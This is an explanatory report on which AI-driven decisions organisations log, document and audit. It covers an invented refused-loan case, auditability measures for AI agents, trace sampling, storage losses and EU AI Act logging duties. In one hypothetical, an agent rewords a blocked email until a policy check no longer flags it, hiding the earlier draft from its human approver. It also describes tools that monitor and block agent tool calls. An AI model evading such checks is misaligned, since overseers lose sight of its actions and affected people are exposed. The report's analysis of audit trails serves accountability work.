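# Which AI-driven decisions organisations log, audit and document

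## What it means to log, document and audit an AI decision

Banks, employers and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Software can record each result in a file, and staff can describe the system in manuals, risk assessments and public registers. A supervisor, an auditor or a court may later read some of these records to judge whether the decisions were right. The law determines part of what an organisation must keep and for how long. The organisation decides the rest, often before the system has made any decisions. The lawyers, engineers and auditors who write about these records use the same few terms (log, audit trail, documentation, audit) but do not always mean the same things by them, so an invented case helps to clarify the terms.

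### One refused loan

A woman applies to her bank for a €15,000 loan. The bank's scoring model, a program that uses data on past borrowers to estimate how likely a new one is to repay, gives her 58 points out of 100, below the bank's cut-off of 60. A loan officer sees the score and refuses the loan. Nine months later the woman complains, and somebody at the bank tries to find out why it refused her. The reason may have been lost from the bank's records at any of five points.

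The earliest of them came well before her application, when the bank drew up its inventory of AI systems. An employee left the scoring model off, reasoning that a loan officer makes the final decision and the model only advises. The bank therefore never applied its rules on AI records to the model. Nobody who looks through those records will notice a gap, because the model does not appear in them.

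Suppose instead that the model is on the inventory and the engineers have set it up to record each score. On the evening she applied, the connection to the credit bureau failed, and the software fell back on a simpler rule that refuses anyone with less than two years at the same address. The engineers had forgotten the fallback when they set up the recording, so the system did not record the decision. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) call this kind of gap "unwitting opacity", where the people responsible for a system do not think to record some relevant part of the process. A careful reader can still find the gap by comparing totals. If the bank posted 900 refusal letters in March but its files contain only 870 refusals, 30 records are missing.

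The software may instead have recorded only an application number, a time and the word "refused", without the income figure that went into the model, the version of the model or the score. The bank can then confirm that it refused the applicant, but it can't use the record to explain why. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using tools such as databases and payment systems. A log may show that an agent queried a database but omit both the query and the reply.

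Or the record was full and the bank deleted it after six months, three months before she complained.

The bank may also have kept complete records without having any person or program check them. Suppose the software mistook her monthly income for her yearly income. The wrong figure has been in the records since the first evening, along with the same mistake in two hundred other applications. Her complaint may get her own case corrected, but it won't lead to corrections in the other two hundred unless somebody searches for them.

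The order of these losses matters when an organisation reports on itself, because a bank that reviews every refusal in its files can truthfully claim complete review even if a third of its refusals never reach the files. Different people are also responsible for each step. A compliance officer draws up the inventory, engineers decide what the software records, someone with a storage budget sets the deletion date, and a manager decides whether anyone has time to read the records.

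### The terms, applied to the loan

From here on, "decision" means an output or action of an AI system that settles, or helps to settle, what happens to a person, an asset or another system. This includes a loan refusal that an AI system helped to settle, even if a loan officer signed it. Cobbe and colleagues similarly count a decision as automated even when the software only supplies information on which a person then relies, in whole or in part. They contrast this with EU data protection law, which applies its higher standards only to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The definition includes assets and other systems because an agent can move money or delete files without any applicant being involved.

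A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically as it runs. The glossary of NIST, the US standards body, defines an *audit log* as "a chronological record of system activities". The bank's log for that evening might run to thousands of lines, most of them about pages loading and connections opening. An audit trail is a set of linked records that lets a reader follow one decision "from inception to result", in the words of NIST's entry for *audit trail*. For the loan, the trail would link the form she filled in, the data that the credit bureau returned, the version of the model, the score, the screen that the officer saw and the letter. Each of these may be in a different log, and nobody can link them without a shared application number.

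Some writers extend the audit trail back to the people who approved the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose chat assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version was running at the time, with which instructions and settings, who had approved its release, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix since. By this definition, the refused applicant's trail would identify whoever set the cut-off at 60.

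James Alan Miller, writing for the trade publication TechTarget, uses "audit trail" more narrowly, for a record showing only that something happened: a user logged in, a system produced a recommendation, somebody approved it. He prefers "decision trail" for a record of the evidence that was available, what the AI did with it and what the human reviewer actually saw. The definition above covers both. Logs and audit trails also differ in who reads them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a developer who reads records during an incident with an auditor or regulator who may arrive long afterwards and have access to only part of the system. On this view, tagging log lines "compliance" does not make them evidence that the later reader can use.

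System documentation covers a system as a whole. *Documentation*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, separates documenting the processes behind a system's design and implementation from documenting the explanation of its outcome. The process records it suggests include the specifications an organisation considered and rejected, and the training it gave the staff who use the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out a questionnaire for Canada's federal departments, with 65 questions on risk and 41 on safeguards. Departments complete it when they begin to design a system and again before they put it into service, so the system has not yet made any decisions about people that they could record.

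A company can therefore have extensive documentation on a system and no record of what it decided about one person. The bank in the example may hold an impact assessment, a validation report, the supplier's contract and a model card (a short standard sheet on what a model is for and how well it performed in tests), but none of these contains the applicant's name. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, finds this split in the EU's AI Act, using creditworthiness as the worked case. The technical file that the act requires describes how the parts of a system fit together in general, not how they interacted on a particular occasion. Suppliers must keep that file for ten years, whereas the minimum for logs is six months. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives examples of what a deployer, the organisation that uses a system, may keep to prove that it complied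 with the state's new law, and these are also about the system: version identifiers, changelogs and notes on changes made to reduce harm.

More documentation of this kind would not fill the gap. As Cobbe and colleagues point out, reviewers need a record of what actually occurs, because daily practice tends to drift from an organisation's written workflow. The officer's manual may require her to check every refusal within five points of the cut-off, but it does not show whether she checked this one. According to Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often record which rule somebody applied, on whose authority and within what limits. Investigators also need documentation to interpret the logs, since they can learn little from an entry of "58" without an explanation of what the points measure.

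In a review, a person or a program reads records to judge whether decisions were right. A supervisor who goes through twenty refusals every Friday is reviewing, and so is a script that flags incomes below the minimum wage. An audit is more formal. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit*, requires a systematic and independent process that gathers evidence and measures it against stated criteria. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) distinguish audits by who carries them out: the organisation itself (the bank's own audit department), a customer examining its supplier (the bank inspecting the firm that sold it the scoring model), or an outside certifier or authority (a financial regulator).

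An audit's result depends heavily on its criteria, which may be only the organisation's own policies. If the criterion is that a bank has an approved policy for its models, an auditor can find the policy in the bank's documentation and report a pass without reading any of the refused applications.

### Which decisions are consequential

A consequential decision has a large or hard-to-reverse effect on someone's rights, money, liberty, health or safety. A routine decision is frequent, and its effect is small and reversible. Few people would want an audit trail for every spell-checker suggestion, and the ICO similarly accepts less detail for a system that recommends groceries or films than for one used in recruitment. The effect that counts is the one on the person concerned, so a refusal by a bank that turns down 900 people a month can still be consequential, because the applicant may lose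 a home.

The judgement depends on how severe the effect is, how easily someone can undo it, and how many people it affects. The closest established match comes from human rights. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* rates the harm that companies do by its gravity, the number of people affected and how far those people can regain what they had. Any one of the three can be enough to make an impact severe. Canada's questionnaire sorts systems into four levels by their effect on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, and takes account of duration and reversibility. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat page described little impact as "reversible and brief" and very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual". The page also lists the number of clients among the reasons to repeat the assessment more often.

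Colorado's legislature instead listed the areas its statute covers: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A list is easier to apply than a judgement about effects, but it is somewhat less precise, since a mortgage and a small overdraft both count as lending.

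The definition by effects is hard to apply in two cases. Suppose an online supermarket's software raises the price of coffee by 20 cents for a million customers. Together they lose €200,000, but each loses only 20 cents, which the shop could easily refund, so each price change is routine. Colorado's legislators would also exclude these changes, since they count a price difference only where it is likely to limit someone's access to one of the listed fields. Now suppose the software charges the extra 20 cents mainly in poor districts. Neither a single price nor the total would be enough to detect this. Detecting it would require the pricing rule, its successive versions, and enough individual prices to compare districts. The consequential decision here is the adoption of the rule. When software makes trivial decisions in large numbers, there is reason to record the pattern and whatever produced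 it, even though each decision remains trivial and a full audit trail for each would add little.

The other case is a ranking, which hardly looks like a decision. Four hundred people apply for a job, software ranks them, and the recruiter reads the top thirty. One applicant is number 212. Nobody has rejected her, and her status on the website stays at "under consideration" until the post is filled. The software sorts the list each time the recruiter opens the page, and that sorting ends her application. The outcome is hard to reverse because she has no reason to suspect it. The ranking meets the definition if one judges it by its effect rather than by the form of the output. The Colorado General Assembly took that view. It lists ranking among the ways software can influence a consequential decision, although it exempts search and advertising, which involve much the same sorting.

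Most of the 370 unread applicants would not have got the job anyway, but nobody can tell beforehand which of them lost a real chance, so it seems safer to treat the whole ranking as consequential. An ordinary event log will show only the thirty profiles the recruiter opened, because an unread applicant generates no event. To record the ranking, the employer would have to save the whole list, including the part below where the recruiter stopped.

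### The worry and its three readings

The worry about these records is that organisations document their routine decisions well and their consequential ones badly. A bank might keep every message from the chatbot that gives its opening hours, but almost nothing from the model it uses to refuse loans. Stated this loosely, the worry combines three claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

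It can be a claim about systems, that those with the most serious effects are undocumented because somebody judged them out of scope, as the bank's employee did with the scoring model. Testing this means comparing inventories and public registers with the systems organisations actually use.

The claim can also be about single decisions inside a well-documented system. It may be that the refusals that matter most went through the unlogged fallback, left only a bare line in the log, or had records that passed their deletion date. Checking a register won't test this, because the system is listed there. Someone has to request the records of particular people and see what comes back.

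An organisation may also keep full records that nobody reads. More logging, the obvious remedy for unrecorded decisions, could make this problem worse. Cobbe and colleagues warn that reviewers who receive everything may have too much to sift through.

All three claims are comparative. The worry is that organisations keep better records of routine decisions than of consequential ones, so a bank that keeps poor records of everything does not support it. Any test also needs a count of the consequential decisions made, taken from a source other than the records in doubt, such as the number of refusal letters posted, payments stopped, or candidates who applied and heard nothing.

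## What a record must hold for a decision to be reconstructed

A bank can store millions of log lines and still be unable to explain why it refused a loan. Nian and colleagues set out what a log must contain to make such an explanation possible. They wrote their requirements for AI agents, which may take dozens of steps before anyone notices a result, but most apply equally to a credit score.

An investigator must eventually give a verdict on what the system did, in what circumstances it did so, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the record, and the authors call these properties the five dimensions of auditability.

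| Dimension | The investigator's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record (coverage); share of needed details that survive for each recorded action (fidelity) |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances? | Share of a run's phases that appear in the record; amount of activity in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply with the rules? | Share of rules that a reader can check from the record; delay before a violation becomes visible |
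| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Level of protection against tampering, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

A run counts as auditable if the main measures meet a set of thresholds. The thresholds vary with the deployment, and the paper gives no guidance on setting them, so anyone deciding whether a real system passes must choose them first.

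### An email that took two attempts

In one example, a company's agent looks up customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained confidential details. The log records only the lookup and the sent email. It omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the text and tried again, and a human approved the second attempt.

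An investigator with only the two entries would see an ordinary lookup followed by an ordinary message. But the missing steps could have happened in two quite different ways. The agent may have removed the offending passage, as intended, and the approver confirmed that the new version was fine. Or the agent may have reworded the passage until the check no longer detected it, and the approver never saw the earlier draft. The investigator needs both drafts, the rule that blocked the first one, and whatever the approver had on screen to tell which happened.

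The measures for the first dimension are simple fractions:

- coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded detail ÷ all relevant actions
- fidelity = the average, over the recorded actions, of (needed details recorded ÷ needed details)

Suppose five steps of the email run matter: the lookup, the blocked attempt, the second attempt, the approval and the sending. The log records two of them, so coverage is 40%. Suppose also that reconstructing a step requires four details (the time, the tool, what the agent passed to it and what came back). If the log records only the time and the tool, fidelity is 50%.

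Fidelity is an average over only the logged actions. If the log had kept all four details of the lookup and the sent email, fidelity would be 100% even though the approval was missing. Coverage depends on which actions count as relevant. The paper leaves that choice to whoever deploys the system, and it scores a run with no relevant actions as 100%. A company that counted only sent emails would also score 100% on this run. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list of actions counted as relevant.

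A gap in the log is also ambiguous. A missing approval entry could mean that nobody approved the email or that the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. In the bank's case, an entry reading "no human review" would be far more useful than no entry.

### How one missing field can defeat a rule

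An organisation might let an agent email customer data only after a human has approved the message. Checking compliance with this rule requires three facts about each email: whether it contained customer data, whether a human approved it, and whether the approval came before it was sent. If the log format has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the record whether any email complied, however many entries the log has. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three results when someone checks a rule against a record: comply, violate and undecidable.

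The paper states this as a proposition with a short proof. Each rule has a set of required fields. A reader can decide the rule only if the record preserves every one of those fields somewhere among the steps that could bear on the rule, including steps such as approvals. If a required field is missing from all of those steps, the rule is undecidable.

The paper itself calls this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definitions. It matters in practice because a developer fixes the log format once and every later entry follows it, so a single omission affects every decision of that type. If four of a company's ten rules depend on approvals and the log omits them, at most six are decidable, and adding the field today does not fix last year's entries. The bank's rule about checking refusals close to the cut-off is undecidable for the same reason if its record holds only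 the score and the letter.

The converse does not hold, since a field may exist but be empty or wrong. The proposition also covers only rules that a program could check. It does not cover the paper's example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer, because checking that rule requires judgement about the content. Much of what people dispute about consequential decisions also requires judgement. A complete set of fields would help someone judge whether a bank treated an applicant fairly, but it would not settle the question.

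A record needs separate fields for responsibility. An employee may give a task to one agent, which passes part of it to a second agent. The second agent may then choose an outside plug-in that calls a commercial service. A log that names only the last caller leaves out the employee and the first agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably make every consequential action traceable to a human, limited to what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They prioritised research papers, so companies may have better unpublished arrangements.

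### Four levels of protection

An investigator cannot rely on any of this if someone could have edited the record. Nian and colleagues grade protection in four levels. Level 0 offers none, as in an ordinary database table that an administrator can change without trace. At level 1 the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link ties them together. At level 2 each entry carries a hash, a short code computed from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. At level 3 the organisation also signs entries with a digital key, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the organisation's own system.

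Protecting a log does not rule out earlier changes to it. If a bank signs its logs after six months, the signature proves that nobody has altered them since, but an employee could have rewritten a score in the fifth month. Each level of protection also covers only the entries that exist, so a signed log may still omit half the decisions.

### What the authors tested

*Auditable Agents* supports its argument with three tests, each using a tool that members of the same research group built.

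Nian and colleagues examined whether public agent code is ready for auditing. Their scanner, which *Agent Audit* (2026) describes, reads program code and configuration files without running them. It reported 617 security findings in six prominent open-source agent projects, classed 269 of them as critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. The researchers reason that code without basic security is unlikely to meet the harder demands of an audit.

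That inference is rather weak, since a tool that accepts unchecked input may still log every call. The count also calls for caution. On a benchmark of 42 known vulnerabilities, the scanner found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, but *AgentLens* (2026) objects that a flaw in the code may be impossible to trigger in a real run, and reports that the scanner yielded no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, another agent project. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because the project grants those permissions on purpose. The 617 findings are best read as places in public code that deserve inspection. They don't show what logs companies keep when they run such code, and some of the six projects, such as the benchmark MLAgentBench, are research software.

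Another test measured the delay added by Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Aegis checks each call against the organisation's rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human. Over 1,000 consecutive calls it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, whereas a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It also produced signed, hash-chained records, which is level 3. The short delay weakens one excuse for not logging, that it would make agents too slow, but it doesn't show that organisations have installed such programs. The breakdown of the 8.3 milliseconds lists the network round trip and the rule check but not the wait for the record to be safely written to disk, which can be the slow part.

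The remaining test measures what an investigator can recover once the logs are gone. Several agents often write parts of one text, and a company may copy that text into a report or ticket without recording which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), also led by Nian, describes a method that slightly skews each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that an auditor who holds the keys can later work out which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder trial, with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was 21.51–24.45%, compared with at most 4.17% for other methods.

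The method recovers only authorship and the order of passages, so "recovering missing logs" overstates what it does. It cannot recover a database query, an approval or the reason for a refusal, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace anywhere. The method also works only if the company embedded the keys beforehand, and a company that took that precaution has probably kept some logs.

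The paper acknowledges the larger gap in its evidence, which includes no complete audit of any deployed system and no examination of commercial deployments. Its framework is therefore useful mainly as a specification, and evidence on what organisations actually record has to come from elsewhere.

### Coverage by count and by value

A correct coverage figure can hide the most important gap in a company's logs. Suppose a company's software makes 100,000 payment decisions in a year. The company logs 99,900 of them, worth £10 each. The other 100, worth £20,000 each, pass through an older system that logs nothing. Coverage is 99.9%, but the unlogged decisions account for about two-thirds of the money.

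The organisation logged 99,900 of its 100,000 decisions, or 99.9%. By value, the logged decisions account for £999,000 of £2,999,000, or 33%. A board that saw only the first figure would not know that the unlogged decisions covered two-thirds of the money.

The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the company logged all 100 large payments but lost the records of 10,000 small ones, coverage by count would fall to 90%, but coverage by value would be almost 97%. An engineer with a target for coverage by count would still prefer to lose the records of the large payments.

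Fidelity hides the same problem because it gives every recorded action equal weight. Suppose the older system did write an entry for each large payment, but with only one of five needed details, while the entries for small payments had all five. Average fidelity would be 99.92%. Nian and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in their measures for phases. A run with 90% of its phases on record, they point out, may be missing one step or a thousand, so they also measure how much activity the missing phases contained. But they measure it by duration or number of steps, so a missing approval of a £20,000 payment, which may take one second and one step, would count for little.

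Weighting by money suits payments, but it works badly for decisions that mainly affect liberty or health, and it can mislead even in finance. Losing £200 in benefits may harm a family more than a disputed £20,000 invoice harms a large firm. It is simpler to report coverage separately for consequential and routine decisions. In the example, this gives 0 out of 100 for the large payments and 99,900 out of 99,900 for the small ones, and nobody has to agree on how to convert harm into money. The organisation still has to decide in advance which decisions are consequential.

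### Where developers put log statements

A log entry exists only if someone has written a line of code, called a log statement, to produce it. Researchers have studied where developers place these statements, mostly to improve debugging. *Automated File-Level Logging Generation for Machine Learning Applications using LLMs* (2025) summarises a study of two industrial projects at Microsoft, in which developers logged unexpected situations that would raise an error and points they considered critical to the program's execution path. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) cites work on industrial safety-critical systems, where logging was largely informal and depended on the individual developer's expertise. It also cites a study which found that many failures in large distributed systems had produced no log entry.

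This is a sensible way to work for people who repair software. But a refused loan is usually the normal output of code that ran as intended. It raises no error, and the developer may see no reason to log more than the result. Log statements are therefore probably more common around technical faults than around routine decisions that are bad for a person. The studies do not test this directly, since none of them sorted log statements by how the code affected people.

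*Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Khomh and Li, 2023) examined 110 open-source projects and found about one log statement for every 290 lines of code, compared with one per 30 lines in earlier studies of C and C++ programs and one per 51 in Java. In a random sample of about 2,000 log statements, 35.83% belonged to model training and 3.66% to deployment, when a model goes into use. *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar pattern in 33 deep-learning projects, where most log statements were in training, model loading and evaluation.

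Foalem and colleagues note that the imbalance is partly due to there being more training code. A company that took a model from one of these projects would also normally write its own software around it, with its own logging. Still, the deployment statements that Foalem and colleagues quote record details such as the name and format of the model being installed. A developer who inherited only this code would have a detailed history of the model's training and hardly anything on its later decisions.

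AI agents now write some of this code. Ouatiti and colleagues compared 4,550 code changes proposed by agents with 3,276 from people working on the same projects. In 45 of the 77 projects with any logging changes, agents altered logging in a smaller share of their changes than people did, though in a typical project the difference was only about 16%. In most projects, agents placed log statements in error-handling code about as often as people did. Agents and people differed more in conditional branches, where a program chooses between options such as "approve" and "refuse". People put a larger share of their log statements there than agents did in 28.6% of projects, although there was little difference in nearly half.

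Telling the agents to log did not help much. Of 1,308 changes with visible instructions, only 61 included one about logging. Agents complied in 5 of the 41 cases that called for new log statements, although some agents may never have received the file containing the instruction. The paper suggests automatic checks that reject code without the required logging. Such checks would also suit code that people write, if someone has listed which decisions need a log entry.

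*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) presents a case study of ZeroClaw, a framework on which companies can build their own AI agents. Yu found no structured trail of the agent's actions. Of the framework's 200 source files, 161 contain error handling and 68 contain logging. ZeroClaw has a dedicated component for reporting events in a structured form, but those 68 files bypass it and write directly to a general log. Code for human approval is spread over 17 files, only one of which belongs to the approval module.

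Yu counted files by searching one project's code for telltale patterns, and was arguing for a particular way of reorganising that code, so the figures may not hold for other frameworks. But they show how easily an approval field could go missing. The relevant code is in 17 places, each of which may need to record the approval, and a gap in any one makes the corresponding rule undecidable.

### Keeping a sample

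Organisations also deliberately discard records because of their volume. A large online service divides its work among many small programs, and engineers follow a request through them with a trace, a record of everything the request set off. *Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the volume of traces in modern systems at terabytes a day. Companies therefore keep only a sample, a practice that *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) describes as widely deployed in industry.

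In head sampling, the simplest form, the software chooses at random whether to record each request as it arrives. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives a default rate of 0.1% for Jaeger, an open-source tracing tool, and rates as low as 0.001% in some production systems. Even at a higher rate of 1%, an event that happens five times a month has a 95.1% chance (0.99 to the fifth power) of going unrecorded that month. It would take about 300 occurrences, or five years, for the chance of having recorded at least one to reach 95%. If an applicant wants to know about her own refusal, the chance that it was recorded is 1%, however many other people the same fault affected.

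Random sampling leaves ample records of routine decisions but almost none of rare ones, even if nobody intends this. In a test system that Yang and colleagues describe, 24.3% of the paths through the software account for 82.3% of all traces, so a random sample consists mostly of near-copies of the same healthy runs.

The alternative is tail sampling, in which the software records every request in full and decides what to keep once the request has finished. A rule to keep every run that ended in a refusal would keep all five of the month's events. But the company must first collect everything, which Zhang and colleagues estimate takes a hundred times the collecting capacity of a 1% head sample. They propose a method that collects less. Each machine holds the details in its own memory and sends them on only if a program detects a symptom such as an error or a long delay. Otherwise it overwrites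 them, possibly within tens of seconds.

These methods were made for engineers and look for technical symptoms. *Gleaner* scores each trace by adding 5 points for a failed step, 2 for an error message and 1 for a warning, plus an amount for unusual slowness. A wrongful refusal that the software produces quickly, with no faults or warnings, scores zero. The refused applicant complained after nine months, long after any machine would have overwritten the details. *UniSage* (2025) presents a sampler that always keeps structurally unusual runs, even when it detects no fault. It might well have caught the bank's forgotten fallback rule if the fallback had produced a trace, but it would not favour a bad refusal that followed the same path as thousands of good ones.

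An organisation could add its own criterion for keeping traces, such as the amount of a payment or the result of an application, since this information is usually available by the time the software finishes. In the payments example, keeping a 1% sample of the small payments (999 traces) and all 100 large ones gives 1,099 traces. When consequential decisions are rare, storage costs are a weak argument against keeping full records of them, although the organisation must still pay to collect traces for every payment unless the software can identify large ones at the start.

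The research on sampling concerns diagnostic traces. A bank would normally also store the outcome of every application, unsampled, in its business database. When sampling drops a trace, the bank loses the detail of how the application was processed, such as which credit bureau replied, which version of the model ran and whether the fallback took over.

### Losses in storage

A system may create an entry but lose it before it reaches the disk. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the example of an agent that asks to refund $450. The software that checks its actions approves the request and the agent pays, but a moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes, including the refund's entry. The entries form a hash chain, the protection at level 2, but the shortened chain still passes verification because every remaining link is intact. Nothing in the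 chain shows that the entry is missing.

Shaw reproduced this in an experiment. Databases can confirm a write before the data is safely on disk, which is faster, or wait until it is. With the faster setting, crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, at least one in each, yet every chain still passed verification. Shaw then tested a design that saves the record safely before giving the agent an answer. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, with 13 kinds of fault from crashes to full disks, the chain contained every decision the software had returned. Shaw could detect losses only by comparing the chain with a separate list of requests kept outside the system, much as the bank would have to compare its files with its refusal letters.

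With the safe setting, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and one customer's chain could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second on the laptop Shaw used. A company whose agents make thousands of small calls a second may prefer the fast setting because of that limit, but a bank that refuses 900 loans a month would never come near it.

Someone also has to decide whether the software should refuse an action when it cannot write the record, or allow the action and leave a marker that something happened without a decision on file. The product Shaw tested allows the action by default. Even a complete chain does not show everything that followed from the decisions it lists. In the fault tests, 4,548 decisions reached the agent's software after it had stopped waiting, and another 287 requests got no answer although the chain held a decision for them.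 An auditor who counted every recorded "allow" as an action would include some that never took place.

A decision can be reconstructed only until someone deletes its records. Deleting all records at the same age does not account for how long people take to question different decisions. People notice a bad spelling suggestion at once, but a loan applicant may need months to learn that a refusal was unusual, find advice and complain. A bank that deleted every record after six months would therefore lose almost nothing it needed for routine decisions, but much of its evidence on disputed ones. Where the law sets a minimum retention period for logs, that period may be no longer than six months.

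The parts of an audit trail may also have different deletion dates. Suppose the bank keeps its refusal letters for six years, its scores for two and the credit bureau's replies for 90 days. After 90 days, the bank still has the letter and the score but can no longer check whether the score was based on correct data.

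## Which decisions the law requires to be recorded

Whether a bank may delete its credit bureau's replies after 90 days depends on which fact triggers the legal duty to keep a record. Lawmakers have used four triggers: the field in which the software works, the effect of a decision on a person, the absence of a human from the decision, and the type of organisation that makes it. All four are relevant to the refused loan. Lawmakers have singled out credit scoring as a field, the applicant was denied credit, a loan officer signed the refusal, and the organisation was a bank.

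The European Union's AI Act relies mostly on the field of use. It divides its duties between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the act as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed it in July 2026. Its main rules on records are these:

| Trigger | What the act requires | Who is responsible | For how long |
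|---|---|---|---|
| Field: a use on the high-risk list | Logs of events that help to detect risks and monitor the system | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months |
| Field: a use on the high-risk list | Technical documentation on the system | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Effect: a listed system contributes to a decision with legal or similarly serious effects | An explanation on request, but no extra record | Deployer | No period stated |
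| No human in the decision | No extra record | – | – |
| Organisation: a financial institution | The same logs, as part of its financial records | Provider and deployer | The period in financial services law |
| Organisation: a police force that searches recorded footage for a face | An entry in the police file for each use, and annual reports | Deployer | No period stated |

### The fields on the list

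The logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because Annex III of the act lists its intended use. The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services.

Within each area the annex names particular uses, and closely related ones can fall outside it. It includes software that scores people's creditworthiness but excludes software that detects financial fraud. If a bank's fraud software wrongly freezes a family's account two days before the rent is due, the credit entry does not require a log, although the family may be worse off than the woman who was refused €15,000. The insurance entry covers life and health policies but not car or home policies. The employment entry is much wider, ranging from targeted job advertisements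 to software that monitors workers' performance.

The act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and systems that exist solely for scientific research, whatever their effects. It also excludes testing before a system's release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Under Article 6, a provider may conclude that its own system is not high-risk even though its use is listed as high-risk.

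The definition of an AI system leaves a smaller gap. Software qualifies only if it "infers" from its input how to generate an output. The bank's fallback rule, which refuses anyone with less than two years at the same address, doesn't infer anything because an engineer wrote the cut-off by hand. The bank could therefore argue that it doesn't have to log these refusals, which are its least defensible, although a regulator might well treat the rule as part of the scoring system around it.

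Colorado's new statute also starts from a list of fields, but it suggests that deployers keep records describing the system as a whole.

### What the log must contain

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, track its performance after release, and monitor its operation. The article does not list the fields a log must contain for most systems, and it does not mention explaining a decision to the person affected. A provider could therefore argue that a log of errors, accuracy readings and version changes is enough, even if it omits the loan applicant's score of 58 points.

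The act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Here the log must contain at least:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

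If police scan the crowd in a railway station for a wanted man and the software wrongly matches a commuter to him, the required record would include the commuter's image, the name of the watchlist and the names of the officers who confirmed the match. It need not include the similarity score for the two faces or the minimum score that counted as a match. An investigator would want both scores to judge whether the officers should have doubted the result.

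The record also does not have to include images that produced no match. If the wanted man walked past the camera and the system failed to match him, the log may show only that the system was running at the time. Privacy is a good reason for this omission, since a complete record would contain every passenger's face.

The verifiers' names matter because Article 14 normally bars a deployer from acting on a biometric match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The log may then contain only one verifier's name, even though a false match in these fields may lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

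Article 12 concerns what a system is able to record and does not directly require a deployer to keep the recording switched on. But Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Much of what a deployer must do about logging therefore depends on how carefully the provider writes the instructions.

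### Six months at least

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for "a period appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. An organisation that deletes its logs after six months may still have broken the rule if a longer period was appropriate.

Neither article explains how to work out the appropriate period, and the text gives some support to arguments on both sides. An applicant could argue that people often dispute hiring or lending decisions late, so six months is too short for software whose purpose is to help make them. The employer or lender could reply that Article 12 describes logs as a tool for monitoring and risk detection, and that six months is ample for both.

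Other EU or national law can also set a different period, and both articles mention data protection law in particular. That law gives the bank a reason to delete logs sooner, because a log detailed enough to explain a refusal also contains personal data. A data protection officer may want the bank to delete the log on the day the six months end.

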